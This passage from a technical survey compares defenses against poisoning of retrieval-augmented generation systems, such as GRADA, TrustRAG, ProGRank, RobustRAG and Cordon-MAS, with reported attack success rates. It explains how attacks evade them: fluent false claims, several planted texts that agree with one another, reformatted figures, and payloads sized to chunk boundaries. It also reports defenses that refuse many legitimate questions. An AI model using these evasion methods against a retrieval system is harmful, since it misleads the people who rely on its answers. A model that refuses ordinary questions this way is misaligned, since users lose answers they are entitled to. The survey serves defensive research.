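Pathmanathan and colleagues acknowledge a more serious limitation. A text that says Mount Everest is in Spain is just as relevant to a question about Everest's location as a text that gives the right answer. It needs no added words to rank high, so there is nothing to average away or mask. Similarly, nearly every fragment of a false leave policy would score as well as the matching fragment of the real one. They conclude that a defense at generation has to deal with such texts. Their retrieval defenses therefore miss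 a large part of knowledge poisoning, since plain false claims often rank high without added words.

*Safeguarding RAG Pipelines with GMTP* (2025) also argues that poisoned and relevant documents both lie close to the question in the embedding space, so a classifier that used only their vectors would confuse them. GMTP uses the retriever's gradients to find the words that contribute most to the match, then hides them and has a second language model estimate how likely each word was in its position. This detects words that look out of place, so it would miss a well-written false sentence that contains none.

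### Edits that barely move the vector

The problem is worst when an insider changes one figure in a genuine document. A separate paper on *RAGShield* measured how far such edits move a passage's vector. Across 174 pairs of original and altered passages, the average cosine similarity was 0.9989 with one embedding model and 0.9979 with another. On 100 pairs made from real IRS publications, the average was 0.9996 and the lowest value was 0.9974.

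The size of the change made almost no difference. Raising a tax deduction from $22,500 to $72,500 left the similarity at 0.9998. The paper explains this with a bound. Many embedding models produce a passage's vector by averaging the vectors of its n tokens. If an edit changes t of these, each by at most B, the average moves by at most

(t / n) · B.

For one changed token in a passage of 200, that is B/200, regardless of the dollar amount involved. The paper presents this as a theorem, but the proof assumes that the other tokens' vectors stay fixed. In transformer models, including both of those tested, each token's vector also depends on its neighbours, so the measurements are better evidence than the proof.

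Comparing vectors gives a defense almost no evidence of this kind of attack. In a test with 100 altered figures, 90 percent of attacks got past RAGPart and 89 percent got past TrustRAG, a clustering defense described below. The paper tested its own reimplementations of both defenses, which reproduced mainly the vector analysis. The original TrustRAG also has a language model look for contradictions, so it might do better.

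The paper's alternative, RAGShield, compares each figure with the same quantity elsewhere in the store. This check can run at ingestion or on retrieved passages. It stopped all 430 attacks on the tax documents, but the test altered only figures that appeared in at least two passages, and only 86 of the store's 199 distinct quantities did. When the attacker knew how RAGShield extracted figures and wrote them in unusual ways, detection fell to 69 percent. Every successful attack got through because the extractor missed the figure.

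### Comparing the candidates with one another

Tran and colleagues point out that a reranker handles a few dozen texts instead of millions, so comparing them with each other is practical. *GRADA* (Zheng, Gema and colleagues, 2025) uses such comparisons to look for texts that match the question closely but have little in common with the other results.

GRADA retrieves ten texts, ranks them and passes on the best five. It treats the texts as points in a network and gives the link between texts i and j the weight

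wᵢⱼ = max( sᵢⱼ − α · (sᵢ + sⱼ), 0 ),

where sᵢⱼ is the similarity between the two texts, sᵢ and sⱼ are their similarities to the question, and α sets the size of the penalty. Suppose α is 0.2. Two clean texts that each have a similarity of 0.6 to the question and 0.5 to each other get a link of 0.5 − 0.24 = 0.26. A planted text with a similarity of 0.9 to the question and 0.3 to the clean texts gets links of 0.3 − 0.3 = 0.

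The system then passes scores along the links, as Google's PageRank does for web pages. Each text receives a small fixed share plus 85 percent of the scores its neighbours pass to it. With ten texts, one without links scores 0.015 while the linked ones average 0.1, so a planted text with no links ranks last.

With GPT-3.5-Turbo writing the answers and one poisoned text per question, PoisonedRAG's success rate fell from 55.7 to 3 percent on Natural Questions and from 46.5 to 8.5 percent on MS-MARCO. The penalty accounts for part of the drop, since a version that used only embedding similarity between texts reduced the rates to just 26.1 and 29 percent. That version was enough against injected instructions, cutting their success rates from 98 to 2 percent and from 88 to 3 percent. Rerankers built only to judge relevance barely affected attack success.

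The result in the example above depends on there being only one poisoned text. If the attacker plants two similar texts, they link to each other. With a similarity of 0.9, that link would be 0.9 − 0.36 = 0.54, and the same arithmetic gives each text a score of 0.1, the average for clean texts, so both could easily make the top five. Zheng and colleagues planted only one because they expected a clustering step to merge near-copies first. They also retrieve at least twice as many texts as they need so that poisoned texts will not form the majority, but five poisoned texts would already make up half of ten, and an attacker can plant more than five.

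A larger pool seems to help. *ProGRank* (Yin, Qi and Cheng, 2026) tested GRADA with five PoisonedRAG texts and 50 clean passages per question, and attacks succeeded only 3 to 8 percent of the time. This makes sense if GRADA ranked the whole pool, because an average score isn't enough to reach the top five of 55.

The clustering step in *TrustRAG* (Zhou, Lee and colleagues, 2025) relies on the opposite assumption, that texts planted for the same question tend to be unusually similar because one model wrote them all to match that question. The system divides the retrieved texts into two clusters by their vectors and removes a cluster if it is suspiciously dense. It first measures how many word sequences the texts in the cluster share, to avoid discarding clean texts grouped with a single poisoned one.

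Clustering can do little against a single planted text, and Zhou and colleagues handle that case in a second stage, where the language model compares the texts with its own knowledge. With Mistral Nemo and one PoisonedRAG text per question, clustering alone changed attack success from 68 to 54 percent on HotpotQA, from 51 to 40 percent on Natural Questions, and from 43 to 44 percent on MS-MARCO. Using both stages lowered it to between 11 and 13 percent. Clustering also lowered accuracy by 3 or 4 points when there was no attack.

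GRADA therefore treats similarity to the other results as a reason to trust a text, while TrustRAG treats very high similarity as a reason to suspect it. Either can be right, depending on how many texts the attacker has planted, but the attacker chooses that number and the defender doesn't know it.

*GuardRAG* (2026), a newer defense that removes duplicates and then clusters a larger pool, has the same difficulty. The paper acknowledges that the pattern may be too weak to detect when the system retrieves only a few poisoned texts, and that genuine documents that closely agree can look like a coordinated attack. For example, if a company copied its carry-over rule word for word into the leave policy, the staff FAQ and the guide for new employees, those three documents would form a tight cluster, and a planted text that contradicted them would fall outside it.

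### Looking for texts written to match the question

Other defenses look for signs that somebody wrote a text to rank highly. ProGRank, Yin and colleagues' method, tests how stable each match is. It repeats the comparison between question and passage 20 times with slight disruptions, such as dropping random tokens. Each time, it computes a gradient, a vector that shows how the similarity score would respond to small changes in a few of the retriever's parameters. The gradients should point in similar directions if many parts of the passage support the match, but a match that depends on a few optimised tokens should produce different gradients whenever those tokens drop out.

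ProGRank measures the agreement among R gradients g₁ to g_R as

Rep = ‖ (1/R) Σ gᵣ ‖ / √( (1/R) Σ ‖gᵣ‖² ).

Rep is 1 for identical gradients and 0.71 for two gradients of equal length at right angles. The system subtracts −log(Rep) from the passage's score, which is 0 in the first case and 0.35 in the second. It also subtracts a penalty for runs that stray far from the average gradient. Both penalties apply mainly to high-scoring passages, since the others would not reach the model.

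Yin and colleagues compared ProGRank with GRADA and GMTP against three attacks that use gradients to optimise their text. The percentages are averages over the three attacks for HotpotQA, Natural Questions and MS-MARCO, in that order. A language model judged whether each attack succeeded.

| Defense | Attack success | Correct answers under attack | Seconds per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.2 / 75.6 / 89.1% | 0.9 / 16.5 / 8.1% | not reported |
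| GRADA | 8.1 / 5.5 / 2.7% | 28.6 / 56.7 / 42.6% | 0.9 |
| GMTP | 2.1 / 9.3 / 6.9% | 16.6 / 28.0 / 22.0% | 14.6 |
| ProGRank | 0 / 0 / 0% | 39.0 / 38.2 / 44.7% | 4.7 |

ProGRank stopped every attack by this measure, but the system still answered most questions incorrectly or not at all. GRADA let a few attacks through, but it took about a fifth of the time and gave many more correct answers on Natural Questions, so an operator who cares about useful answers could reasonably prefer GRADA. Without an attack, ProGRank lowered F1 (overlap with the reference answer) from 0.44 to 0.30 on HotpotQA and slightly on MS-MARCO, but raised it somewhat on Natural Questions.

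Unlike most of these papers, *ProGRank* includes an adaptive test, in which the attacker optimised the poison against the defense. The attack's success rate rose only to between 1.6 and 3.4 percent, which is encouraging for defending against optimised text. The test does not show whether the defense would catch a fluent false statement, which has no fragile tokens to expose. Yin and colleagues themselves do not assume that all poison is unstable. Their experiments also ranked only about 50 clean passages per question, not a full store.

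*Defending RAG Against Knowledge Poisoning Using Cross-Encoder Activation Signals* (Moradi, Noughabi and colleagues, 2026) presents CEG-RAG, which uses the reranker's internal activations, the numbers it computes on the way to a relevance score. Because a cross-encoder reranker processes the question and chunk together, its activations can carry more information about how the two relate than separate vectors do. A classifier uses these activations to estimate whether any retrieved chunks are poisoned and, if so, which ones. The system then replaces those chunks with others, so the model still receives the same amount of context.

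The classifier detected more than 85 percent of poisoned sets and located more than 88 percent of poisoned chunks, with very few false alarms. Attack success fell by an average of 88.74 percent, so an attack that had succeeded 90 percent of the time would succeed about 10 percent of the time. Operators who already run such a reranker may find it an attractive place for a detector. But the classifier has to learn to recognize poisoned content, and the reported results cover only one poisoning attack, so its performance on unfamiliar attacks is uncertain.

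FilterRAG, the method in *Defending Against Knowledge Poisoning Attacks During Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025), filters retrieved texts by word density. A small language model first answers the question from each text alone. The system then removes texts in which the relevant words are suspiciously dense. This suits PoisonedRAG, whose texts are short and combine the question with repeated support for one answer. But an entry in a staff FAQ has much the same form, so the filter could remove it too. An attacker could also lower the density by writing a longer text.

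### Keyword search and the choice of retriever

An operator can also make the ranking harder to manipulate by combining two kinds of search. BM25, a standard keyword method, scores a text by the words it shares with the question and gives rare words more weight. Thornton (2026), in *Semantic Chameleon*, combines it with vector search as

score = α · v + (1 − α) · b,

where v and b are the vector and BM25 scores, each rescaled to run from 0 to 1. With α at 0.5, a planted text that scores 1.0 on vectors and 0.1 on keywords gets 0.55. A genuine text with 0.8 and 0.9 gets 0.85 and ranks above it.

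Thornton attacked a store of 67,941 posts about computer security with pairs of documents. An attack succeeded only if both documents reached the top five results. Attacks optimised only for vector similarity succeeded in 19 of 50 attempts against vector search alone, but never succeeded against the combined search at any of three settings of α.

The adaptive result is much less favourable than the paper's summary suggests. Thornton reports that attackers who optimised for both kinds of search succeeded 20 to 44 percent of the time, and compares this with 38 percent for the original attack. But the 20 to 44 percent counts only attacks that also stayed out of the results for harmless questions, and by that stricter measure the original attack on vector search succeeded 6 percent of the time. By the looser measure, both documents reached the top five in all 25 adaptive attempts. Those attempts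 used a sample of 2,000 posts, where a planted text has far fewer rivals, so the two experiments aren't directly comparable, but they provide no evidence that the combined search obstructs an attacker who prepares for it.

It also failed to keep the simpler attack out of a second collection. In a sample of 2,000 Wikipedia articles, both documents reached the results in all 25 attempts, with or without keyword search. Thornton counts these as failed attacks because the documents also appeared for harmless questions. That would make them easier to notice but wouldn't protect the person who asked the targeted question.

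Keyword search has its own weakness, which appears in the broadest experiment on these choices. In *Influence Factors on RAG Poisoning*, Pereira, Maia and colleagues (2026) ran all 432 combinations of two datasets, three retrievers, three values of k, three arrangements of clean and poisoned databases, four chunking settings and two language models. They then used regression to estimate the effect of each choice.

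| Change | Poison among the results | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| From BM25 to graph-based search | −17.0 points | −14.3 points |
| From BM25 to vector search | −4.0 points | −7.3 points |
| From HotpotQA to MS-MARCO | −10.3 points | not among the five largest effects |
| From k = 2 to k = 5 | +9.2 points | not among the five largest effects |
| From Llama 4 Scout to gpt-oss-120b | not among the five largest effects | +16.9 points |

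BM25 was the most exposed retriever, probably because it counts shared words and each poisoned text opened with a sentence that included the question itself. But BM25 stopped Thornton's first attack, which matched meanings without matching keywords. Neither keyword search nor semantic search is safer in general, so switching between them mainly changes which attack works best.

The study partly supports defending retrieval, because the retriever, the dataset and the number of texts retrieved largely determined whether poisoned content reached the language model. Chunk size and overlap made little difference within the narrow ranges tested. Operators may be able to leave the language model unchanged, but it had the largest single effect on attack success in this experiment. Part of the benefit of graph-based search came from the system declining to answer about 8 points more often than with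 BM25.

The effects of dataset and retriever interacted most strongly. The better retrievers had a clearer advantage on MS-MARCO than on HotpotQA, where questions require several documents, so a retriever that performs well on one collection may help little on another.

### Rewording the question and retrieving more text

The simplest retrieval defenses change the search without trying to identify poisoned texts. In the black-box PoisonedRAG attack, each poisoned text begins with the target question, so Zou and colleagues had a language model reword the question before the search, hoping the poisoned texts would no longer match. The attack still succeeded on 79 to 93 percent of questions, depending on the dataset.

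Rewording the question fails because good embedding models give both versions nearly the same vector. This defense gets weaker as retrievers get better at recognising meaning. Pathmanathan and colleagues reworded the documents instead, which worked against tokens chosen by gradient, because paraphrasing tends to remove them, but not against copied questions or AdvRAGgen's fluent text.

Zou and colleagues also tried retrieving more texts, so that clean ones would outnumber the five poisoned ones. With 50 texts, poison makes up at most 10 percent of the context, but the attack succeeded 41 percent of the time, down from 90 percent or more originally. The attacker can respond by planting more texts, or by using an attack like CorruptRAG that works even when clean texts far outnumber the single poisoned one.

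Pereira and colleagues found that larger values of k increased exposure, but their experiment covered a different range. Going from two texts to five gives poisoned texts more places in the results. Going from five to 50, when all the poison is already in the results, adds mostly clean text. Retrieving more texts therefore both admits poison and dilutes it, and the balance depends on how many poisoned texts the attacker has planted.

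Several defenses retrieve a larger pool of documents and filter it before any text reaches the model. *Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation against Poisoning Attacks* (2025) retrieves extra documents and removes suspicious ones based on their perplexity and their similarity to one another. GRADA and GuardRAG also start from a larger pool. The extra documents give the filter more text to compare, and the filter can remove the poison instead of relying on the model to ignore it. This is a better use of a large pool than passing all of it to the model, provided that the filter's signal is reliable. Perplexity is a doubtful signal because fluent poison often has lower perplexity than clean text.

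The larger pool also has to contain clean texts on the same subject, but a company's store may hold only one document on a given rule. If an insider alters that document, the next 45 results will be about other subjects, such as parking, expenses and sick pay, so they can outnumber the altered document without contradicting it.

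## The case for defending at generation

By the time the model answers, it no longer matters how poisoned text got in. A hidden paragraph in an uploaded file, a planted web page and an insider's edit to a leave policy all reach the model as words in its context. A defense at this stage works on those words, along with the question and a draft answer. Xu and colleagues call such a defense the last layer before harmful context becomes an unsafe answer or action.

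Most filters at earlier stages look for signs of poison, and an attacker who knows the signs can try to avoid them. Some defenses at generation limit how far any one passage can move the answer, so they don't need to recognise poison. For some questions, this limit provably holds against an attacker who knows everything about the system. Xu and colleagues note that researchers rarely test defenses against adaptive attackers, and name RobustRAG, the best-known isolation defense, as one of the exceptions.

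### Answering from each passage separately

Suppose the system retrieves k passages, puts the question to the model k times with a different passage each time, and takes a majority vote. Let A be the answer with the most votes and B its closest rival, so that A's lead is

L = votes(A) − votes(B).

An attacker who replaces one passage can at worst turn a vote for A into a vote for B, which reduces the lead by 2. After m replacements the lead is still at least L − 2m, so A is certain to win if

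L > 2m.

| Passages | Votes before the attack | Lead | Replacements that cannot change the winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 to 0 | 5 | 2 |
| 5 | 4 to 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 5 | 3 to 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 10 to 0 | 10 | 4 |
| 10 | 8 to 2 | 6 | 2 |
| 10 | 6 to 4 | 2 | 0 |
| 10 | 4 to 0, six give no answer | 4 | 1 |

The guarantee depends on how many genuine passages answer the question, and the CorruptRAG experiments showed that there are often fewer than three. Two votes and three blanks give a lead of 2, which replacing a single passage can erase. The vote also protects whichever answer was winning, even if it came from genuine passages that are out of date.

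RobustRAG, which Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, uses a slightly less strict version of this rule for multiple-choice questions. Planted passages push the lowest-ranked genuine ones out of the top-k, so the rule counts only the k − m genuine passages that remain and requires A's lead among them to exceed m. With a 6 to 4 split and one planted passage, the simple rule gives no guarantee. But if the tenth passage voted for B, the other nine split 6 to 3, and A's lead of 3 exceeds the required margin of 1.

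Voting works badly for free text, because "Everest" and "Mount Everest" would count as different answers. Xiang and colleagues therefore designed two other ways to combine the isolated answers.

In keyword aggregation, the system extracts the keywords from each isolated answer and counts each keyword once per answer, so a poisoned passage can't raise a count by repetition. It keeps the keywords whose count reaches

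μ = min(0.2 · n, 3),

where n is the number of passages that produced an answer other than "I don't know". The model then answers the question again from the surviving keywords alone. If all ten passages produce an answer, μ is 2 and a word that comes from only one of them is dropped. If three genuine documents and one planted text mention carried-over leave, n is 4 and μ is 0.8, so both "five" and "fifteen" survive. The system lists the keywords alphabetically, so the model can't even tell that "five" came up three times.

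Decoding aggregation combines the isolated runs as the model writes. At each step, the system adds up the probabilities that the runs assign to each candidate token. It accepts the top candidate if its lead exceeds a threshold η, and otherwise uses the token the model would choose with no passages. A probability can't exceed 1, so m poisoned passages can add at most m to a false candidate's total. If the leading token is ahead by more than η + m among the genuine passages, the attacker can't change it.

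Xiang and colleagues tested both methods on ten Google Search passages per question, one of them poisoned. Certified accuracy is the share of questions that the system provably answers correctly whatever text the attacker puts in that passage. On multiple-choice questions, it was 71 percent with Mistral-7B and 69 percent with Llama 2, compared with ordinary accuracies of 81 and 78 percent. On questions with short free-text answers, certified accuracy was 26 to 38 percent. Ordinary accuracy was 53 to 71 percent, usually close to that of the undefended system. With five of the ten passages poisoned, certified accuracy was zero.

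Protection against actual attacks was better than the certified figures, which are calculated for the worst possible text. The table shows attack success first with Mistral-7B, then with Llama 2.

| Attack and dataset | No defense | Keyword aggregation | Decoding aggregation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injected instructions, RealtimeQA | 66 / 97% | 15 / 12% | 5 / 5% |
| Injected instructions, Natural Questions | 85 / 93% | 11 / 10% | 7 / 6% |
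| False facts, RealtimeQA | 80 / 76% | 15 / 11% | 11 / 3% |
| False facts, Natural Questions | 37 / 38% | 12 / 9% | 7 / 5% |

Isolation worked against both kinds of attack because it limits a passage's influence whatever the passage contains. It is poorly suited to questions that require combining documents.

Later tests by other researchers are less favourable. *SilentRetrieval* (2026), which presents a newer attack, grouped isolated answers with similar meanings and took a majority vote. Attack success fell from 57.5 to 38.2 percent with five passages and to 31.4 percent with ten. In *Cordon-MAS*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) found that RobustRAG reduced average attack success over five datasets from 27.5 to 14.3 percent. On SciFact, a set of scientific claims to be judged true or false, attack success was still 44 percent, down from 62.

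The SciFact test fell largely outside the conditions of the guarantee. Yu and colleagues describe the standard attack as one planted document per question, but they report 238 poisoned documents retrieved for 50 SciFact questions, or nearly five of every ten passages. Their sample answers refer to "both groups", which suggests that they divided the passages into only two groups, in which case one poisoned group could tie the vote. RobustRAG allows larger groups. Xiang and colleagues found that groups of three removed a 7-point loss of ordinary accuracy in one setting, but that larger groups lowered certified accuracy.

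### Separating instructions from data

A language model receives the operator's instructions and the retrieved passages as one stream of text, so it can follow a sentence in a passage as if it were an instruction. Developers have three main ways to separate the instructions from the passages.

The simplest defense at generation is to mark the retrieved text, either by putting a distinctive boundary around it or by altering it throughout in a recognisable way, and to tell the model not to treat anything marked as a command. This works with a rented model, but it relies on the model to comply. Structured queries put instructions and data in separate fields. Software removes anything in the data that imitates a field boundary, and the developer trains the model to obey only the instruction field. Developers can also train a model on documents that contain planted commands, rewarding it for ignoring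 them. Both kinds of training require control over the model, so most operators depend on their provider for them.

All three address injected instructions. If a planted text tells the assistant to refuse questions about leave, a model that treats the text as data can report that the document contains this sentence and continue. A planted text that falsely says fifteen days of leave carry over contains no instruction. The model is supposed to take facts from its documents, so it would repeat the false figure even if it separated instructions from data perfectly. The same is true of CorruptRAG's texts.

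A similar difference appears in the 2025 benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, which tested seven defenses against 13 attacks. Defenses that adjusted prompts or retrieval procedures worked against attacks meant to make the system refuse to answer, but did little against attacks that planted a specific false answer. The benchmark covered more than separating instructions from data, so its support is only indirect.

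Yu and colleagues argue informally that no prompt can fully shield a model from text in its context. To judge whether a word is suspicious, the model has to attend to it, and attending to it affects the computation that follows. This is a reason to doubt that the influence can be exactly zero, but it doesn't show that prompting must fail, because a small influence need not change the answer. Xu and colleagues describe a defense, SDAG, that changes the attention itself. It restricts attention among the retrieved documents so that one malicious document has less effect on how the model reads the others, but it too requires control of the model.

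### Checking the evidence against the model's own knowledge

To catch a false fact, the system needs something to compare it with. AstuteRAG (Wang, Wan and colleagues, 2024) uses what the model learned in training. The model first writes a short passage from memory, or none if it has nothing reliable to add. The system labels this passage as internal and the retrieved ones as external. The model then groups the passages that agree, identifies conflicts, discards irrelevant material, proposes an answer for each group and picks the most reliable. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence* (2025) lists the criteria for this choice as source, confirmation by other sources, frequency, thoroughness and the model's own confidence. An attacker can imitate several of these by planting a few detailed texts that agree.

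Wang and colleagues examined 1,000 questions, each with ten passages from ordinary Google Search results and no planted attack. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answer from memory conflicted with the retrieved evidence in 19.2 percent of cases. Memory was right in 47.4 percent of those conflicts and the retrieved text in 52.6 percent, so always trusting one side would be wrong about half the time. For a question about a private leave policy, the model would usually have no memory to compare with the retrieved text.

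InstructRAG asks the model to explain how the retrieved passages support its answer, in the hope that writing the explanation will expose irrelevant or misleading passages. Developers can train a model to do this or put examples in the prompt.

Tan, Zheng and colleagues (2026) compared these methods with RobustRAG in *PRA-RAG*, which proposes a rival defense. They retrieved eight passages per question and poisoned about 20 percent of them with PoisonedRAG texts. The percentages below are averages across two small models, Mistral-7B and Vicuna-7B, and three datasets. The number of model calls follows from each method's default settings.

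| Defense | Attack success | Correct under attack | Correct with no attack | Model calls | Seconds per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39% | 28% | 62% | 1 | not reported |
| RobustRAG, keywords | 12% | 50% | 56% | 9 | 26 |
| AstuteRAG | 14% | 44% | 50% | 2 | 15 |
| InstructRAG, examples only | 16% | 21% | 39% | 1 | 7 |

InstructRAG more than halved attack success, but the system gave fewer correct answers under attack than it did with no defense. It mostly replaced the attacker's answer with other wrong answers or refusals. The trained version might do better. AstuteRAG gave much better answers, but its protection varied by model. Attacks succeeded on 5 to 9 percent of questions with Mistral-7B and on 14 to 30 percent with Vicuna-7B. One would expect this variation, since the defense depends on how much the model knows and how well it judges conflicts.

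RobustRAG's results also depended on the model. With no attack, it raised average accuracy slightly with Mistral-7B but lowered it from 65 to 50 percent with Vicuna-7B. Even so, it had the best averages in the first three columns, and it doesn't use the model's knowledge to decide which passages are true.

TrustRAG, the clustering defense, also uses the model's knowledge in its second stage. In tests by Yu and colleagues, their version refused 27 percent of clean questions but only 12 percent of poisoned ones, and it reduced attack success only from 27.5 to 26 percent. Most operators would be better off without a check that blocks legitimate questions more often than attacks.

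A detector can check for poisoning by examining the model's internal activations as the model answers. *RevPRAG* (2024) attacks a RAG system to produce poisoned answers, records the activations behind them, and trains a classifier to distinguish those activations from the ones behind normal answers. Its poisoned examples came from three known attacks: PoisonedRAG, GARAG and PAPRAG.

RevPRAG's classifier adds little work for each question, since it uses activations the model computes anyway. But the operator needs access to the model's internals, which rules out most rented models, and must retrain the classifier after changing the model. RevPRAG also only flags an answer as poisoned, so the system still has to refuse, search again or fall back on another defense. RevPRAG's value against unfamiliar attacks is uncertain, as is that of the reranker-based detector CEG-RAG.

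### Keeping raw text from the answering model

A model can detect a problem without acting on it. Yu and colleagues prompted a model to look for contradictions between documents, ignore suspicious claims and admit uncertainty. Attack success on SciFact and Natural Questions fell only from 34 to 24 percent, and the model endorsed false claims even where its written reasoning had identified the contradiction. "I don't know" also appeared in 82 percent of its responses. Because the two rates total more than 100 percent, some responses must have both expressed doubt and endorsed the false claim. Using one call to judge the documents and another to answer lowered attack success to 10 percent.

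Their own system, Cordon-MAS, prevents the model that writes the answer from reading any retrieved document. It divides the work among four roles, which can all use the same underlying model:

- An extractor reads the documents and turns them into short claims, each with an entity, a relation, an object and a source.
- An auditor compares the claims from different documents without seeing the documents themselves.
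- A gate decides whether the approved claims are enough to answer the question.
- A synthesizer writes the answer from those claims.

The auditor scores the risk of a claim c as

R(c) = I(c) · (1 − S(c)),

where I(c) measures how much the answer would change without the claim and S(c) is the share of claims about the same entity, from other documents, that agree with it. It rejects claims with a risk above 0.65. Suppose one planted text says that fifteen days carry over and three genuine documents say five. The false claim has no support, so even with an influence of 0.8 its risk is 0.8 and the auditor rejects it.

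If the attacker plants three such texts and the store holds only one genuine policy, each false claim agrees with two of the other three. Its risk is at most 0.33, so the auditor accepts it. The true claim has no support, so the auditor rejects it if its influence exceeds 0.65. Even when there is no attack, the formula assigns a high risk to a lone genuine policy, because that policy has no support and determines the whole answer.

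In the main experiment, with DeepSeek-Chat and 50 questions from each of five datasets, Cordon-MAS cut average attack success from 27.5 to 2.1 percent, but it also refused 40 percent of clean questions. Where Yu and colleagues checked correctness, it was right on 78 to 86 percent of the questions it answered, compared with 46 to 67 percent for the undefended system. They estimate that it correctly answered about 49 percent of all questions, including those it refused, compared with 53 percent without the defense. For a medical assistant, far fewer wrong answers may justify many refusals, but an employee asking about leave would probably stop using an assistant that refused so often.

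The 2.1 percent figure is fragile. Yu and colleagues repeated the SciFact test with 100 new questions, a larger sample that they consider more reliable. Without a defense, attacks succeeded 65.3 percent of the time. The rate was 46.9 percent with the original auditor, compared with 2 percent in the first sample. An improved auditor, which also checked whether each claim was plausible given the model's own knowledge, lowered the rate to 26.5 percent. In the corresponding test on Natural Questions, attacks succeeded 4 percent of the time, compared with 8.1 percent without a defense.

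Attackers who know about the auditor can also exploit its reliance on agreement between documents. When several planted documents supported one another, 70.3 percent of their claims passed the audit, and approved false claims got through the whole pipeline in 63.3 percent of cases. Five CorruptRAG-style texts per question succeeded on 26 percent of SciFact questions, even with the improved auditor. Yu and colleagues conclude that agreement within the store is no longer independent evidence once an attacker controls several sources, and that the system then needs provenance or another outside check.

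They attribute the protection mainly to keeping raw text away from the synthesizer, but their own experiment suggests otherwise. When they removed the auditor, the synthesizer still saw only extracted claims, yet average attack success rose from 6 to 41 percent, higher than the 27.5 percent for the undefended system in the main experiment. Extracting claims from a document removes persuasive wording and probably most injected commands, but it leaves false facts intact. Most of the protection against false facts seems to have come from comparing sources.

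### What the extra model calls cost

Xiang and colleagues measured 0.5 to 1.7 seconds for RobustRAG to produce short answers from ten passages on one A100 graphics processor, 1.16 to 3.65 times as long as without the defense. Its ten isolated calls don't take ten times as long, because each processes only one passage and they can run in parallel. Tan and colleagues measured 26 seconds, which supports the complaint that RobustRAG is too slow for real-time use, but their test may have run its nine calls one after another.

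Much of the delay in the faster test came from worked examples in the prompt, which the system repeats for every passage. Decoding aggregation took 0.51 seconds instead of 0.44 with one example, and 1.32 instead of 0.46 with four. Decoding aggregation needs the model's token probabilities, so operators whose provider doesn't supply them have to use the slower keyword method.

Yu and colleagues report that Cordon-MAS makes three or four model calls per question, with 2.2 times the delay and 2.8 times the cost of the undefended system. In *SilentRetrieval*, using isolation with a reranker and combined keyword and vector search took six times as long with five passages and 11 times as long with ten.

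For an assistant that answers 10,000 questions a day from eight passages each, keyword aggregation would add 80,000 model calls a day. Screening 100,000 documents at ingestion, with one call each, would take as many calls as keyword aggregation would add in 30 hours. An operator could reserve isolation for questions where a wrong answer would be especially harmful, such as those about payments or medication.

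### When models resist the context

Defending at generation relies on the component that the attack is designed to mislead, and language models tend to accept the documents they are given. This is a weakness of prompting, InstructRAG and AstuteRAG, which all ask the model to assess the evidence. It matters much less for isolation, which runs the model separately on each passage, so a poisoned passage adds only one vote for the false answer even if the model accepts it completely.

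Models also don't always follow the retrieved text. In the main experiment by Yu and colleagues, DeepSeek-Chat with no defense endorsed the false claim on 62 percent of SciFact questions but only 8.2 percent of Natural Questions. Natural Questions mostly covers widely known facts, while SciFact covers specialised research findings. In one case, a poisoned text placed tracheids, a type of plant cell, in the wrong tissue, and the undefended model still gave the right one. Models seem to resist poisoned text best on questions they could answer without retrieval, where an operator has the least need for RAG.

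Prior knowledge can't be the whole explanation, because the building-regulations assistant works in a specialised field and still resisted most attacks. A more capable model doesn't necessarily resist better, either. In a comparison of undefended systems, GPT-4o endorsed the false claim on 52 percent of SciFact questions and 38 percent of Natural Questions, while the much smaller Qwen2.5-32B did so on 38 and 6 percent. Yu and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o was easier to mislead because it follows instructions more readily. All of these are older models, so the exact rates may not hold for newer ones.

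The number of poisoned passages matters as well as their share of the context. When Yu and colleagues retrieved 20 passages instead of five, with just under half poisoned in both cases, attack success against the undefended system rose from 36 to 64 percent on SciFact and from 28 to 52 percent on HotpotQA. The additional genuine passages didn't offset the repeated false claim.

When Zhang and colleagues added texts with the correct answer to the HotpotQA store, attacks weakened much as they had on Natural Questions. Black-box PoisonedRAG's success fell from 81 to 20 percent, and that of the stronger version of CorruptRAG fell from 99 to 47 percent. Part of the drop occurred before generation, because the new texts displaced poisoned ones from the search results. But when the researchers retrieved more texts from the enlarged stores, attack success did not rise even though more poisoned texts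 reached the model, so the correct texts must also have affected how the model answered. Under isolation, correct texts would also add votes for the right answer if the store contained them.

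## Whether chunking breaks attacks apart or keeps them whole

Most of the defenses described so far work on chunks, so how a system splits its documents affects nearly all of them. Splitting might itself be a defense. If a chunk boundary falls in the middle of a planted instruction or false claim, the model may receive only part of it, and that part may be harmless.

Experiments differ on how much chunking helps. In one, chunking and reranking together cut a well-known attack's success rate from 88 to 13 percent. In others, chunking made no difference. Much of this variation can be explained by how long the attack text is compared with the chunks.

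### The chance that a payload stays whole

Call the stretch of text that has to reach the model in one piece the payload. Suppose a system cuts a document into chunks of C tokens, each of which shares O tokens with the next, and the document contains a payload of L tokens at a random position, with L no larger than C. A new chunk starts every C − O tokens. The last chunk to start at or before the payload holds all of it if the payload begins within that chunk's first C − L + 1 tokens. The chance that some chunk holds the payload whole is therefore

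P = min( 1, (C − L + 1) / (C − O) ).

A payload of 60 tokens (about 45 words) has a 69/128, or 54 percent, chance of staying whole in one chunk when chunks are 128 tokens long and don't overlap. With chunks of 512 tokens and an overlap of 128, the same ratio is 453/384, which is more than 1, so at least one chunk always contains the whole payload.

A payload always survives whole in at least one chunk if it is at most one token longer than the overlap. Overlap protects payloads at a boundary just as it protects sentences. It can also put the whole payload in two chunks, so a single insertion could take two places in the top-k. Without the cap at 1, the ratio is the average number of chunks that hold the whole payload. In the second example that average is 1.18, so about 18 percent of positions put the payload in two chunks.

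*Poisoning the Neighborhood* (Chen, Wang and Zhang, 2026) lists the settings that several vendors recommend or use by default. The table shows the formula's results for three of these settings and three stricter ones.

| Chunk size and overlap, in tokens | Longest payload that always survives | 40-token payload | 60-token payload | 200-token payload |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128, none | 1 | 70% | 54% | never |
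| 128, overlap 32 | 33 | 93% | 72% | never |
| 512, none | 1 | 92% | 88% | 61% |
| 512, overlap 128 (Azure AI Search) | 129 | 100% | 100% | 82% |
| 1,024, overlap 200 (LlamaIndex) | 201 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 1,024, overlap 256 (Google RAG Engine) | 257 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

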